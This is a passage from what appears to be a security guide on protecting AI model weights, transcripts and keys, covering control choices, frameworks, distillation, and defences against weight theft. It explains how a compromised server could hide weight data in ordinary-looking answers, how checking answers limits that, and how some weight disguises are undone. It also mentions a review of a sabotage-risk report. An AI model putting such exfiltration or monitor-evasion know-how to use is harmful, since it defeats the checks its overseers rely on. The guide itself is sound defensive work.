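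Megas and colleagues write that a model is generally as sensitive as its training data and the data it can access in use. Taken literally, this would move Brackwater's weights from harm level 2 to level 4, the level of its transcripts. The lower rating is based on the assumption that the model memorised text about only a few hundred customers. Brackwater should use level 4 until it has tested that assumption.

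### Which controls protect which assets

The table lists the controls that usually protect each asset best, and the choices are judgements. Every asset also needs basic access control.

| Asset | Controls that do most | What they stop | Controls that do little |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Weights and other model artifacts** | Least privilege, network segmentation, patching | An intruder elsewhere in the company reaching the model store; flaws in serving software | Encryption in storage, against someone who controls the serving software |
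| **Transcripts and training data** | Data minimisation, least privilege, supplier management | Loss of old records; bulk reading through one account | Alerts, if the thief can copy the data in seconds |
| **Secrets** | Secret store, short lifetimes, incident response | Use of a key from an old log; long misuse of a stolen key | Segmentation, if the key opens a service on the internet |
| **Source code** | Strong authentication, staff vetting, closing leavers' accounts | Stolen developer logins; some dishonest staff | Encryption, against anyone with a developer's login |
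| **Computing capacity** | Secret store, spending caps, billing alerts | LLMjacking and large bills | Encryption, data minimisation |
| **Unpublished methods** | Least privilege, staff vetting | Staff learning more than their work requires | Patching, against a leak in conversation |

RAND has a more detailed table for model weights, which lists 19 controls and the threats each reduces. It links 16 of them to model theft. Nearly all are ordinary IT measures, such as encryption, role-based permissions, separate networks and guards. The clearest exception is differential privacy, a training method that limits what a model can reveal about any one person's data.

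An assessor can use RAND's table to look for gaps in a plan, but it doesn't show how much each control reduces a threat, and it has no rows for logging or staff vetting. RAND also lists regular backups in secure locations as a defence against theft, which is doubtful. A backup protects against loss and tampering, but it also gives a thief another copy to steal.

### A stolen supplier key

Controls work best when each limits what a thief can do after getting past the others. Suppose Brackwater hires a company to score its assistant's answers and gives the company a key to the transcript database. If a thief breaks into the company and steals the key, then without further controls the thief could copy all 3 million transcripts in under three minutes.

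Brackwater could add four security controls. We assume the transcripts built up evenly over three years and the scoring company needs only one in ten of them.

1. **Scoping:** Brackwater copies a random tenth of the transcripts into a separate folder and issues a key that can only read that folder. The thief can now reach 300,000 transcripts, and no other keys or weights, unless a customer pasted a password into one of the messages.
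2. **Network restriction:** The key works only from the scoring company's network addresses. A thief who tries it from their own computer gets nothing, and the refused attempt warns Brackwater. A thief who is still inside the scoring company's network gets through.
3. **Alert:** The scoring company normally reads about 270 new transcripts a day. If the key reads more than 500 in a day, the system disables it and calls an engineer. The whole folder takes up 1.8 GB, which the thief could copy in about 14 seconds, so an alert that takes a minute comes too late to save it. It still stops the thief from coming back, and Brackwater can warn customers before anyone uses the passwords in their messages.
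4. **Short retention:** Brackwater deletes each transcript from the folder after 30 days. Instead of 300,000 transcripts, the thief finds about 8,200.

If each transcript comes from a different person, scoping alone leaves the loss at harm level 4, since it still affects more than 100,000 people. Adding the retention limit lowers it to level 3. If the scoring company could finish its work within three days, the folder would hold about 820 transcripts and the loss would be level 2.

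The network restriction and the alert depend on what the thief does. Scoping and retention limits work even if Brackwater never learns of the theft, so a company that doubts its monitoring should start with them. Cursor's exposed records were mostly from 2025, so a 30-day retention limit would have removed most of them before the breaches of October 2026.

A patient thief could stay below the alert's threshold and copy a couple of hundred new transcripts every day. Replacing the key each month would limit the theft to a month's worth of new transcripts, provided the thief can't steal the new key too. Anyone with Brackwater's administrator key can switch off all four controls.

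### What the general frameworks ask for

Companies usually start from a general security framework when they choose controls, and the five best-known frameworks require different kinds of things.

| Framework | What it asks for | AI guidance that builds on it |
|---|---|---|
| **NIST Cybersecurity Framework 2.0** | Outcomes in six areas (govern, identify, protect, detect, respond, recover); the organisation decides how to achieve them | NIST's draft AI profile |
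| **NIST SP 800-53** | Specific controls from a catalogue of about 1,000, with starting sets for low, moderate and high impact | NIST's planned AI overlays; SAFE-AI |
| **NIST SP 800-171** | 97 requirements for contractors that hold certain sensitive US government information | Very little; NIST's AI profile cites its stricter companion, SP 800-172 |
| **ISO/IEC 27001** | A management process: assess risks, choose controls, compare them with a list of 93, audit the results and improve | OpenAI's security programme, which the company describes as aligned with it |
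| **SOC 2** | An auditor's report on a service company's controls, which always covers security and may cover availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy | Neither NIST's AI drafts nor SAFE-AI |

SP 800-53 has become the main basis for American AI guidance. NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* argues that the security of an AI system is closely tied to that of the infrastructure it runs on, and that SP 800-53 lets organisations manage the risk with methods similar to those they use for other software. Many organisations already use the catalogue. SP 800-171 is designed solely to protect confidentiality, which makes it relevant to theft, but it assumes that the information being protected is a specific kind of government information.

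RAND's security levels are based on the attackers a system should withstand. None of the five frameworks sets its requirements this way. In SP 800-53, for example, an organisation picks a starting set of controls by the harm a failure would cause. Brackwater therefore can't assume that the moderate set, which has nearly 300 controls, amounts to SL2 or SL3 without comparing the two lists. A SOC 2 report or an ISO certificate doesn't prove that Brackwater meets either level, because what it shows depends largely on which systems and controls the auditor examined.

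### What the AI versions add

NIST's Cybersecurity Framework profile for AI was still a draft in late 2026. Comments on the December 2025 version closed on 30 January 2026. NIST held three online working sessions in April and May, and was still reviewing comments months later. For each outcome in the older framework, the draft adds a priority and notes for three situations: securing AI systems, using AI for defence, and resisting attackers who use AI.

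In their notes on securing AI systems, Megas and colleagues write only that standard cybersecurity practices apply, sometimes with a reason, for nine of the 22 outcomes under "protect", including user authentication, encryption and patching. The substantive additions concern traceable identities for AI systems, permissions for agents, data in use, configuration settings and new kinds of log entry. Megas and colleagues clearly think that ordinary methods also apply to AI systems. That is some support for relying on standard controls, but it doesn't show that those controls are strong enough to stop a particular attacker.

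The overlays, each of which adjusts the controls in SP 800-53 for one kind of system, are further behind. NIST first aimed to publish a draft early in the US fiscal year that began in October 2025, then moved the target to between April and June 2026. *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, the project's web page, still had no draft overlay on 20 October 2026, only a concept paper and an annotated outline. NIST plans an overview and four volumes, on predictive AI, generative AI, AI developers and agents, and hopes to finish them in 2027 if it has the resources.

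The outline covers predictive AI, such as software that forecasts when a machine will break down, so it is only a rough guide to the volume on generative AI. NIST adds guidance to eleven example controls and suggests how often to apply one of them, but it doesn't change the wording of any requirement.

Five of the eleven controls are in the moderate set, which NIST assumes an organisation has in place. The other six are extra, including "Prevent Exfiltration". A company could therefore meet the whole moderate set without a control specifically aimed at stopping data from leaving. NIST's guidance on that control mostly concerns attackers who extract information by using the model. NIST suggests that ordinary IT methods may prevent exfiltration during development, and largely leaves the theft of the files themselves to those methods. The volume for developers may cover weights in more detail.

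The overlays may also need revision before they are finished. NIST builds them by matching its 2025 catalogue of attacks on AI with the controls in SP 800-53. NIST (2026) published a new draft of that catalogue, focused on agents, on 9 November 2026 and is taking comments until 18 December.

Companies can use guidance that other organisations have already published. Kressel and colleagues divide a system into four elements: the environment (machines, networks and storage), the AI platform (its software), the model and the data. They choose SP 800-53 controls for each threat and ask how each control applies to each element. To apply least privilege, for example, Brackwater would ask who can log in to the machines, what the serving software's account can do, who can copy a checkpoint and who can read transcripts. An assessor who asked only about access to the machines would miss the forgotten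 checkpoint.

OWASP is a non-profit that publishes free security guidance. Its *AI Security Overview*, part of the OWASP AI Exchange, helps readers decide who has to apply a control by listing the duties that come with each way of running a model. A company that uses a hosted model still has to secure its own application, prompts, identities and tool permissions. A company that runs a model itself is also responsible for patching, isolation and checking that the model files are genuine. OWASP recommends recording these duties for each component, because one product may combine several ways of running models.

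The AI Exchange separates conventional attacks on a running system from attacks through the model's inputs and attacks during development. It contributes to ISO/IEC 27090, a standard on AI security. A company that follows another framework can start from OWASP's *GenAI Security Industry Framework Crosswalk*, which matches 51 weaknesses of generative AI with controls in 25 frameworks.

*AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025) is mainly for developers of the largest models. This Berkeley profile builds on NIST's AI risk framework and ISO/IEC 23894, a standard on managing AI risk, so it covers much more than security. Two of its recommendations are useful to any assessor. The first is that each organisation should take responsibility for the risks it can deal with much better than others in the supply chain.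 For example, the host should keep its customers' files separate, because Brackwater can't do that from outside. The second is that each organisation should record which controls it considered and why it chose the ones it did.

### Where to start with little money

A small deployer can't do everything at once, so it should begin with the measures that reduce the expected loss most for each day of work. Suppose Brackwater has a 20% chance of losing its transcripts in a year, at a cost of $4 million, so its expected yearly loss is $800,000. The effects and times below are invented, and each row assumes that Brackwater has already taken the measures in the rows above it.

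| Measure | Assumed effect | Days of work | Expected loss afterwards | Saving per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Reduce what each key can open** | Chance falls by a fifth | 1 | $640,000 | $160,000 |
| **Delete old transcripts and forgotten copies** | Cost of a theft falls to $3 million | 2 | $480,000 | $80,000 |
| **Require security keys for every login** | Chance falls by two-fifths | 4 | $288,000 | $48,000 |
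| **Rebuild the network in separate segments** | Chance falls by a fifth | 20 | about $230,000 | about $2,900 |

A week of work removes nearly two-thirds of the expected loss. Rebuilding the network could still be worthwhile, but it would rank last even if its effect were several times as large.

The assessor would have to replace these numbers, but evidence supports the general order. Stolen credentials contributed to several of the 2026 breaches, and RAND's experts rated exposed credentials among the easiest routes for amateurs. Deletion costs little and keeps working without attention, whereas somebody has to answer an alert. A spending cap also belongs in the first week, because it takes minutes to set and can turn a ruinous bill into a small one.

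After that, Brackwater should turn on automatic updates, set three or four narrow alerts that reach a person at weekends, and write one page on who cancels which key. It should also ask its host for the details still missing from its inventory. Formal vetting and a large monitoring system can wait.

In NIST's priorities for securing AI systems, Megas and colleagues put user authentication in the lowest category. They assume that the organisation already has a security programme, so the low rank may reflect how little AI changes the work. It isn't a reason for a company without multifactor authentication to delay adopting it.

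The order also depends on who runs the system. Brackwater's host patches the model servers, so patching takes Brackwater little effort. A company that runs an open model on its own internet-facing machines should patch in the first week, because AI agents can now exploit known flaws cheaply. If the main worry is a dishonest employee, requiring a second person to approve bulk copying should come before security keys, which don't stop someone who is entitled to log in.

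## Protecting weights where standard controls fall short

A frontier developer could adopt every measure on Brackwater's list and still have its model stolen or copied. Encryption protects the weights in storage, but they must be decrypted whenever the model runs. Access control keeps unauthorized people from reaching the weights, but paying customers can still train another model on the model's answers. A state with a large stock of zero-days can probably get past both controls.

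Developers and researchers have proposed extra protections for these cases, and a developer aiming for SL4 or SL5 will need several of them. Some are supported by much more evidence than others.

### Copying a model through its answers

In distillation, a company sends many prompts to a stronger model, stores the answers, and trains its own model to imitate them. If the stronger model shows its reasoning, the new one can learn from the intermediate steps as well. The new model has its own weights and may have a different architecture. It is usually an imperfect imitation, and Brown and colleagues note that models distilled in earlier research typically performed much worse than the originals.

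Model extraction, in the strict sense, aims to recover the weights themselves. It is easiest with a logistic classifier, a simple model that multiplies each input by a weight, adds a constant b and converts the total into a probability p. Anyone who sends the inputs x₁ to xₙ and receives p can write:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b

The only unknowns are the n weights and b, so n + 1 well-chosen queries are enough to calculate them all. Brown and colleagues cite a 2016 attack that recovered a classifier's exact weights through its public interface, and a 2024 attack that recovered the exact final layer of a larger model. Neither attack comes close to recovering a whole language model, which has many layers and whose users see only the final result.

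Access control doesn't stop either method, because the attacker's account is valid or looks valid. Encryption doesn't help, because the service has to give customers readable answers. The attacker never accesses the stored weights, so an assessor should list distillation separately from exfiltration.

### The accusation against six Chinese companies

In September 2026, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI issued a detailed joint advisory accusing DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of distillation. The agencies allege that these companies have extracted billions of tokens (words or parts of words) from American models, including versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, since at least late 2024. The agencies believe the Chinese government probably knew.

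According to the agencies, the companies sent their requests through the developers' own interfaces, cloud providers and resellers that hide the user's identity. They also used "transfer stations", a grey market of intermediaries that get around the developers' regional restrictions. If a developer blocked one route, the companies' software switched to another. Teams shared premium subscriptions to save money.

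The agencies infer from the scale and sophistication of these campaigns that distillation is the core of the companies' AI development. That is plausible, but scale alone doesn't show how much any one model depends on distillation. Some of the details are also hard to reconcile with release dates. The agencies list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the sources for DeepSeek's R1 and V3 models, but R1 came out in early 2025, GPT-5 in August and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 could have contributed only to later versions of the DeepSeek models.

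Separate evidence suggests that the use of American models' output to train Chinese ones is widespread. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents, and found that the practice was increasingly sophisticated, as reported in AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite* (2026).

The main reply is that distillation is common and not itself illegal. The agencies call it a legitimate and useful technique, but they object to its scale, the evasion of safeguards and the breach of developers' terms of use. OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict customers from using it to build competing models. China's commerce ministry said in July that many American companies had distilled Chinese models too (CNA's *Beijing says US firms train AI models on Chinese examples* (2026)). GPT-oss-20b, one of the models on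 the agencies' list for Moonshot, is an open-weight model that OpenAI published for anyone to use.

This reply has some force as a legal and diplomatic argument, but it doesn't reduce the developer's loss, so a developer that wants to protect its investment has to treat distillation as a risk even where no law forbids it.

### Making distillation harder

The US agencies recommend looking for accounts that use far more than their subscriptions would suggest, new accounts that immediately reach their limits, and individual users with the traffic of a large company. They also advise developers to share what they find with cloud providers and resellers, since a campaign spread over many services may look harmless on any one of them.

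The agencies also recommend subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers, so that the data is less useful. They admit that Chinese companies already check the quality of answers to detect such countermeasures. Mistakes would also hurt honest customers. If one account in 10,000 is distilling, and the detector catches every distiller but wrongly flags one honest account in 1,000, about ten honest customers would get worse answers for every distiller caught.

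A developer can also reveal less to all users. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a research agenda for the field, suggests hiding the model's reasoning, returning only the most likely tokens instead of all their probabilities, or adding a little random noise. Each measure makes the service slightly less useful, and none stops someone from training on the final answers. Gekker and colleagues consider distillation an open problem for many uses of AI. For now, a developer can make it slower and more expensive, which may be enough if the model will soon be out of date.

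### Limiting what can leave the servers

To enforce an egress limit, a device between the model servers and the internet counts outgoing data and blocks anything above a cap. The device has to be outside the control of anyone who has taken over the servers, or they could raise the cap. The limit also only covers data that leaves over the network.

Brown and colleagues suggest that a developer could tighten the cap without cutting the service by keeping the language model on servers that send out only text and using separate machines to generate images and speech. In their example of a heavily compressed model, this would increase the time needed to steal the weights from less than four days back to 188. The separation doesn't work for a model that generates images itself.

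Brown and colleagues calculated these figures and did not test egress limits on a real network or measure any effect on speed. Anthropic's preliminary limits of May 2025 suggest that a public service can operate under some kind of cap, but they don't show how tight that cap could be.

Brown and colleagues tested a way to make the weights harder to compress. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, a model with 1.5 billion weights, on a further 100 million tokens while penalising patterns that compression exploits. This made the weights 3–10% harder to compress, which would add less than three weeks to a theft that would otherwise take 188 days.

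Many staff work with the weights every day, so they need a different kind of restriction. RAND's SL3 requires software that lets them use the weights without copying them. For example, a researcher might ask the server to test a checkpoint and receive the scores, but have no command for reading the file.

The security of such an interface depends on which operations it allows. If researchers can run their own programs next to the weights, a dishonest researcher can write one that hides the weights in its results. The developer therefore has to restrict the programs, have someone review them, or cap the size of the results, all of which slow research down. The case for the interface rests on the judgement of RAND's experts, who did not measure how many thefts it would prevent.

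### Confidential computing

Confidential computing protects data while a program is using it. The program runs in a trusted execution environment, an isolated part of the hardware designed to stop the machine's owner from reading its contents. Intel, AMD, Amazon and NVIDIA sell versions of this technology.

If Brackwater's host offered this, Brackwater would upload its weights encrypted and keep the key. When the host started the serving program, the chip would produce an attestation, a signed statement of which code it had loaded. Brackwater's key server would check the attestation against the code Brackwater had approved and, if they matched, send the key to the protected program. The host's administrators could still switch the machine off, but they could no longer read the weights.

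*CLOAKLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) explains that NVIDIA's version of confidential computing encrypts data on its way to the graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that runs most large models, but leaves the weights unencrypted in the GPU's own memory. Confidential computing is often described as running on encrypted memory, which is therefore not quite true of GPUs. Access rules keep other programs out of the GPU's memory. Encrypting that memory too would slow the model down far too much, because the model reads its weights for every token.

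Jain and colleagues say that confidential computing makes answers take about 10–20% longer, a figure they take from two earlier studies. They say that most models run without this protection, partly because of the delay.

The protection depends on several assumptions:

- **The chipmaker is trustworthy.** Its hardware, firmware and signing keys all have to be sound.
- **The approved program is safe.** An attacker who takes over the serving software from inside can read whatever it reads.
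- **Every machine takes part.** Large models often run on many machines, and one without the protection can expose the weights it handles. NVIDIA's encryption also stops at the edge of a group of directly linked chips, so it doesn't cover traffic between racks.

Gekker and colleagues point out that even the most advanced systems rely on dozens of components, and that a flaw in any of them could expose the weights.

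Physical access is another known weakness. In 2025, academic researchers showed that an attacker who could attach a device to a server's memory could defeat protections on Intel and AMD processors and, in some cases, obtain the keys that sign attestations. With such a key, a dishonest host could trick Brackwater's key server into releasing the weights to an unprotected machine. Jain and colleagues argue that someone could also read unencrypted weights by probing a GPU's memory, though they did not demonstrate this.

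Confidential computing therefore protects much better against a curious administrator than against a state that can get into the building. It is still worth having, since administrators and stolen administrator accounts are among the more likely threats. The July agenda ranks it fourth in importance among its priorities for AI security. Gekker and colleagues report that Microsoft is working on it with OpenAI, and Amazon with Anthropic, but that there is a substantial gap between demonstrations and everyday use. One unsolved practical problem is how to investigate an incident on a machine whose memory nobody is allowed to inspect.

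### Hiding the weights in GPU memory

CloakLM, which Jain and colleagues released in June 2026, is meant to hinder an attacker who can read a GPU's raw memory, or the traffic to it, but has not taken over the server's software. Serving software normally stores the weights in long unbroken stretches, in the order the model uses them, which makes a raw copy fairly easy to reassemble.

CloakLM loads the model's layers in random order and scatters the weights across memory in 2-megabyte blocks. The serving software keeps a map of the blocks, which the attacker lacks. CloakLM can reshuffle the blocks while the model is running. It also fills the spare capacity of the link to the GPU with harmless traffic, which slows down anyone copying data over it.

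Jain and colleagues tested it on Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights and on Qwen 3 models with 14 billion and 30 billion.

| Test | Without CloakLM | With CloakLM |
|---|---|---|
| **Reassembling weights from a copy of the memory** | Up to 11 GB in about eight hours | Failed in the same time, even for 64 MB |
| **Rebuilding a small classifier from traffic to the GPU** | About 90% accurate | About 50%, no better than guessing |
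| **Copying 48 GB over the link** | About 45 seconds | More than eight minutes |
| **Speed of answers** | Normal | No measurable change |
| **Loading the model** | Normal | 9 seconds longer for the smallest model, 36 for the largest |

Each shuffle takes between 1.5 and 3 seconds, so frequent reshuffling slows the service. The researchers found little effect if they reshuffled no more than about once every 1,000 to 1,500 model steps. In the traffic test, they simulated the attacker's equipment instead of attaching a real device.

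The results are promising, but they don't show that CloakLM meets Jain and colleagues' goal, which is to make reassembling the model take more effort than training an equivalent one. Eight hours is far short of that. Their attacker also used a crude method, trying different orders of the blocks until the model gave a known correct answer. A better attacker might find statistical patterns that show which blocks belong together.

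Brackwater's model would probably be even easier to reassemble because its base weights are public. Fine-tuning usually changes each weight only slightly, so a thief could match each stolen block with the most similar block of the published base model.

Brown and colleagues tested a different disguise for the weights and found a way around it. One step in a language model depends only on the product of two matrices, A and B. The defender can pick any invertible matrix O and replace A with AO⁻¹ and B with OB. The model's answers stay the same because (AO⁻¹)(OB) = AB. If the defender keeps changing O, pieces of the weights stolen on different days no longer fit together.

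A standard mathematical technique converts the disguised matrices back to a common form. Brown and colleagues got one converted layer working inside a smaller model after only tens of training steps, although recovering a whole model this way looked much harder. Until researchers have tried as hard to defeat CloakLM, an assessor should assume that it only delays a thief. CloakLM also relies on the server's operating system and drivers being sound, so it doesn't protect against an intruder who controls them.

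### Checking that the answers are genuine

A thief who controls a model server can hide pieces of the weights in ordinary-looking answers. For example, the server could write "big" to send a 0 and "large" to send a 1. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* proposes catching this by checking whether the model would have chosen those words.

A language model picks each token partly at random, but the random numbers come from a starting number called a seed. If the developer runs the same model again with the same prompt and seed, it should pick almost exactly the same tokens. The developer therefore logs every prompt, seed and answer, and a separate server reruns a random sample to check the answers. In experiments on this method, tiny rounding differences between runs made more than one token plausible at about 2% of positions.

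A thief can hide data without being flagged only at positions where the checker would accept more than one token. If it would accept k tokens at a position, the thief can send at most log₂ k bits there, which is one bit for two tokens. Without checks, a thief could choose any token from a vocabulary of 130,000 and send about 17 bits per token. If 2% of positions allow two tokens and the rest allow one, the average falls to 0.02 bits per token, or about 0.1% of the unchecked rate.

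The researchers tested four Llama and Qwen models with between 3 billion and 30 billion weights, using 500 prompts from real conversations. For the largest model, a thief could use less than 0.5% of the answers' capacity. They calculate that stealing a 1,000 GB model from a service that sends out 1,000 GB a day would take more than 200 days instead of one.

The practical benefit may be smaller. The one-day figure assumes that the thief can fill all the outgoing traffic with stolen data. Brown and colleagues assume that a thief can use only about a tenth of it while keeping the text normal-looking. That thief would need ten days, so an increase to 200 days is about a 20-fold slowdown. Compressing the weights sixteenfold would also cut the 200 days to about 12.

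The false alarm rate is also uncertain, because the paper gives it as below 1% in one place and 0.01% in another. That could mean anywhere from 100 to nearly 10,000 false alarms per million tokens checked.

The researchers expect checking to add little overhead but did not measure its effect on a live service. Checking an answer takes less computing than writing it because the checker can process all the tokens at once. They estimate that this uses the hardware three to five times as efficiently for short conversations. A developer that checks a sample of answers afterwards doesn't delay its customers, but some data will have left before anyone notices. Holding back answers until they pass would prevent that but would delay them.

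The method assumes that the thief can't tamper with the checking server or the logs, can't predict which answers the server will check, and has no other way to send data out. Someone who has broken into the model servers may well try to reach the checking server next, so the developer needs to isolate it. The method also doesn't prevent distillation, because distillation uses the model's genuine answers.

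### Tracing a stolen copy

Developers can hide a forensic watermark in the weights, much as Mistral marked the copy that leaked. The watermark can help prove ownership and show which data centre or customer lost the file, but it can't prevent theft.

Brown and colleagues watermarked a model by encoding a 128-bit message, enough to record a time and place, as tiny changes to randomly chosen weights in one layer. They added an error-correcting code so that the owner could still read the message if some of its bits changed. Calculating the watermark took 0.1 seconds on one GPU once the model was loaded. The watermark adds no computation when the model answers a question, because the number of weights stays the same.

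The watermark's whole message survived further training on 1.2 million tokens, but that is a fairly gentle test. When the same researchers compressed a model as a thief might, they used a billion tokens to repair it, about 800 times as many, and the compression also changes the weights. They did not test deliberate attempts to remove the watermark, so a capable thief may be able to destroy it.

As with Mistral's model, the owner can read the watermark only after obtaining the stolen copy, which is unlikely if a state runs it in secret. Adding a watermark takes only 0.1 seconds per layer, so it is still worth adding to every copy that goes to a partner or a separate data centre. An assessor should count the watermark as an aid to investigating a theft, but should not lower the estimated likelihood of theft because of it.

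### Protections that exist only as proposals

Gekker and colleagues describe the most ambitious protection for weights, the secure weight module. It would work like a hardware security module, the sealed device that banks and other companies use to hold cryptographic keys. The device can sign a message with a key but has no command to reveal the key. A secure weight module would likewise hold the weights, run the model inside a tamper-resistant case and send out only the answers.

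The module would have no operating system or general-purpose commands, so an attacker would have far fewer components to exploit than in confidential computing. Nobody has built one, and several of its parts don't exist yet.

| Protection | Stage in 2026 | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| **Egress limits** | Anthropic announced preliminary limits in 2025 | Published tests of how tight a public service can make them |
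| **Confidential computing** | On sale | Shared standards for attestation; tools for everyday use; wider use in training |
| **CloakLM** | Research software | Tests against attackers who adapt to it |
| **Output verification** | Research software | Tests on frontier models; measured cost on a live service |
| **Forensic watermarks** | Research | Tests against deliberate removal |
| **Interface that limits what answers reveal about the weights** | Proposal | A way to prove how much information leaks |
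| **Chip that can only run a model, never export it** | Proposal | A working design |
| **Secure weight module** | Proposal | The interface and chip above, and a case that can resist a state |

The interface may be the hardest part, because hardware security modules benefit from decades of research into which operations are safe to allow, and Gekker and colleagues say that no comparable research exists for AI models. The case also has to withstand better-equipped attackers than current tamper-resistance standards were designed for. Gekker and colleagues cite estimates from leading firms that developing such a case would take between 18 months and four years, and they expect the complete module to be several years away. They suggest aiming for a performance loss of less than 10%, but nobody can measure the loss until there is a device to test.

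The agenda draws on the views of more than 20 experts, so its rankings reflect their judgement rather than test results. Three of the researchers work for Irregular, which sells security tests to AI companies, and they disclose that it could profit from some of the recommendations. This conflict of interest matters more for the advice on audits and security testing than for the advice on secure hardware.

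Even a perfect secure weight module would not prevent distillation, because customers would still receive the model's answers. An assessor can include such a module in a developer's long-term plan, but shouldn't lower any current risk rating because of it.

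## Testing the controls and rating the remaining risk

An existing control should lower a risk rating only after someone has tested it. NIST's guide to approving systems for use, SP 800-37, tells assessors to check whether controls are "implemented correctly, operating as intended, and producing the desired outcome".

A control can be correctly implemented and operate as intended, yet still fail to stop a thief. Suppose Brackwater restricts its scoring company's key to that company's network. The restriction is correctly implemented if the setting is on and lists the right addresses, and it operates as intended if the database refuses the key from anywhere else. But if the same key also opens a backup that accepts connections from anywhere, a thief who steals the key can still get the transcripts.

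### What each kind of proof shows

| Proof | What it shows | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| **Written policy** | What managers want staff to do | Whether anyone does it |
| **Certificate or SOC 2 report** | An auditor examined certain controls at a certain time | Systems the audit left out; later changes; how strong an attacker the controls would stop |
| **Configuration review** | The actual settings on the day | Systems missing from the inventory; whether the settings stop an attack |
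| **Penetration test** | Flaws that skilled testers found in an agreed part of the system | Flaws elsewhere, or beyond the testers' time and skill |
| **Simulated attack** | Whether one team could reach a chosen target, and whether staff noticed | Other routes and stronger attackers |
| **Alert drill** | Whether a particular action sets off an alarm, and how fast someone responds | Actions the alert doesn't cover |

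A configuration review is usually the best place to start, because it takes little effort and can cover the whole inventory. Brackwater could check the permissions of all 40 keys in a day or two. The reviewer can use the written policy to see what the settings should be.

Kressel and colleagues warn that assessors who developed their criteria on conventional systems may miss threats specific to AI. Their guide adds interview questions for the controls that AI affects and leaves most of the assessment process unchanged.

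In a penetration test, specialists attack an agreed part of the system and report the flaws they find. In a simulated attack, they pursue a goal, such as copying a marked file from the model store, usually without warning the staff on duty. A simulated attack tends to find fewer flaws than a penetration test but reveals more about how the controls work together.

Either test is limited by the testers' skill and resources. One tester with two weeks and $10,000 has roughly the resources of RAND's OC2. If that tester fails, that is some evidence that Brackwater has reached SL2, but little evidence that it has reached SL3, the target for the transcripts. A successful attack is more informative because it proves that a route exists.

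In an alert drill, someone does what the alert should catch and times the response. Brackwater's scoring key should stop working once someone has used it to read more than 500 transcripts in a day. To test this, an engineer could use the key to read 600 invented transcripts at 3 a.m. on a Sunday, and record when it stopped working and when a person responded to the alert. The drill has to use a valid key, because Uber's alerts did not fire when the intruder had valid credentials.

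A few successful drills are weak evidence that an alert is reliable. An alert that misses one theft in five has a 33% chance of passing five independent drills in a row (0.8^5), but only a 4% chance of passing 14 (0.8^14). Brackwater could automate the drill and run it weekly, which would give it 14 results in just over three months.

NIST allows organisations to assess their own controls or use an independent assessor. An independent assessor has no conflict of interest over how the controls work or who runs them. In a small company, this could be an engineer who didn't set up the control. After a control is repaired, NIST has the assessor add the new result without changing the old one, so the company can see which controls keep failing.

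### What a certificate is worth

Accounting firms issue SOC 2 reports, which can determine whether a company wins a large contract, according to the business magazine Inc. A Type I report covers the design of the controls on one date. A Type II report also covers how they operated over a period, usually several months. The assessor should read the full report, because a badge on a website doesn't show which systems and suppliers the report leaves out, what the auditor tested or which tests failed.

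Certified companies still suffer attacks. Fast Track (2025), a software company, announced that attackers had targeted two of its clients and said in the same notice that it was SOC 2 certified. The auditor may have done nothing wrong, since a SOC 2 report isn't a guarantee against successful attacks.

The audit may also be poor. In March 2026 the anonymous writer DeepDelver (2026), in *Delve*, accused the compliance start-up Delve of faking evidence and writing auditors' conclusions for them. Captain Compliance's *The Delve Scandal* describes an analysis of 494 leaked SOC 2 reports that found conclusions written in advance. Delve denies the allegations.

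One of Delve's customers was LiteLLM, an AI project hit by malware. TechCrunch's *Delve did the security compliance on LiteLLM* (2026) points out that certificates are meant to show strong security policies and can't by themselves keep malware out. Even if every allegation against Delve is false, a buyer can't tell a careful audit from a careless one from the certificate alone. It helps to pick one control and ask for the evidence behind the auditor's conclusion about it.

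### Suppliers that will not open their systems

Few hosting companies would let a customer of Brackwater's size test their network. Even so, NIST expects organisations to make sure that their suppliers provide the information they need to judge the risk. David suggests asking what the supplier holds and what else that would let a thief reach. Brackwater could ask its host for:

- a list of its keys, files and model copies, including those in backups and at the host's own suppliers
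- the full SOC 2 report and a summary of the latest penetration test, with any flaws still open
- an explanation of how the host separates customers, and the date when someone last tested it
- proof that the host has deleted a file of Brackwater's choice, including from backups
- a deadline in hours for reporting a suspected breach

Brackwater can test some things without the host's help. It can try its own keys from the wrong network, or store a decoy key with the host and watch for anyone using it. It can also practise cutting off the host's access to Brackwater's other services, as David advises, and see what stops working.

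If the host refuses to answer, the assessor can't conclude that a control is missing but shouldn't give credit for it either. In the earlier estimate, a possible breach at the host added between 1% and 10% to the yearly chance of losing the weights, depending on how well the host separates its customers. Without evidence of that separation, the assessor should use a figure closer to 10%. Brackwater can then add its own controls, accept the higher risk or change hosts.

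### What outsiders have verified about frontier developers

Outside reviewers have seen confidential documents from a frontier developer, though on subjects other than weight theft. Anthropic gave METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, an unredacted report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. METR found the evidence generally clear but objected to the reasoning in several places. METR (2026) later reviewed the part of another Anthropic report on automated AI research. Neither review tested whether an attacker could reach the weights, but they suggest that a developer could let outsiders examine its weight security under similar terms.

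The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that developers' safety frameworks sometimes lack "genuinely independent audits", numerical thresholds and clear authority over decisions. It credited Anthropic with committing to third-party audits. According to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index*, seven experts graded nine companies using public documents and the companies' own survey answers, so the index is not itself an audit.

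Much therefore still depends on the developers' own accounts. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes an incident disclosed in Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. A few contractors at data-labelling companies exploited a flaw to get an API key and used models, including Mythos Preview, for work outside their assignments. The route stayed open for several weeks, until an outside tip alerted Anthropic, which contained the problem within 90 minutes.

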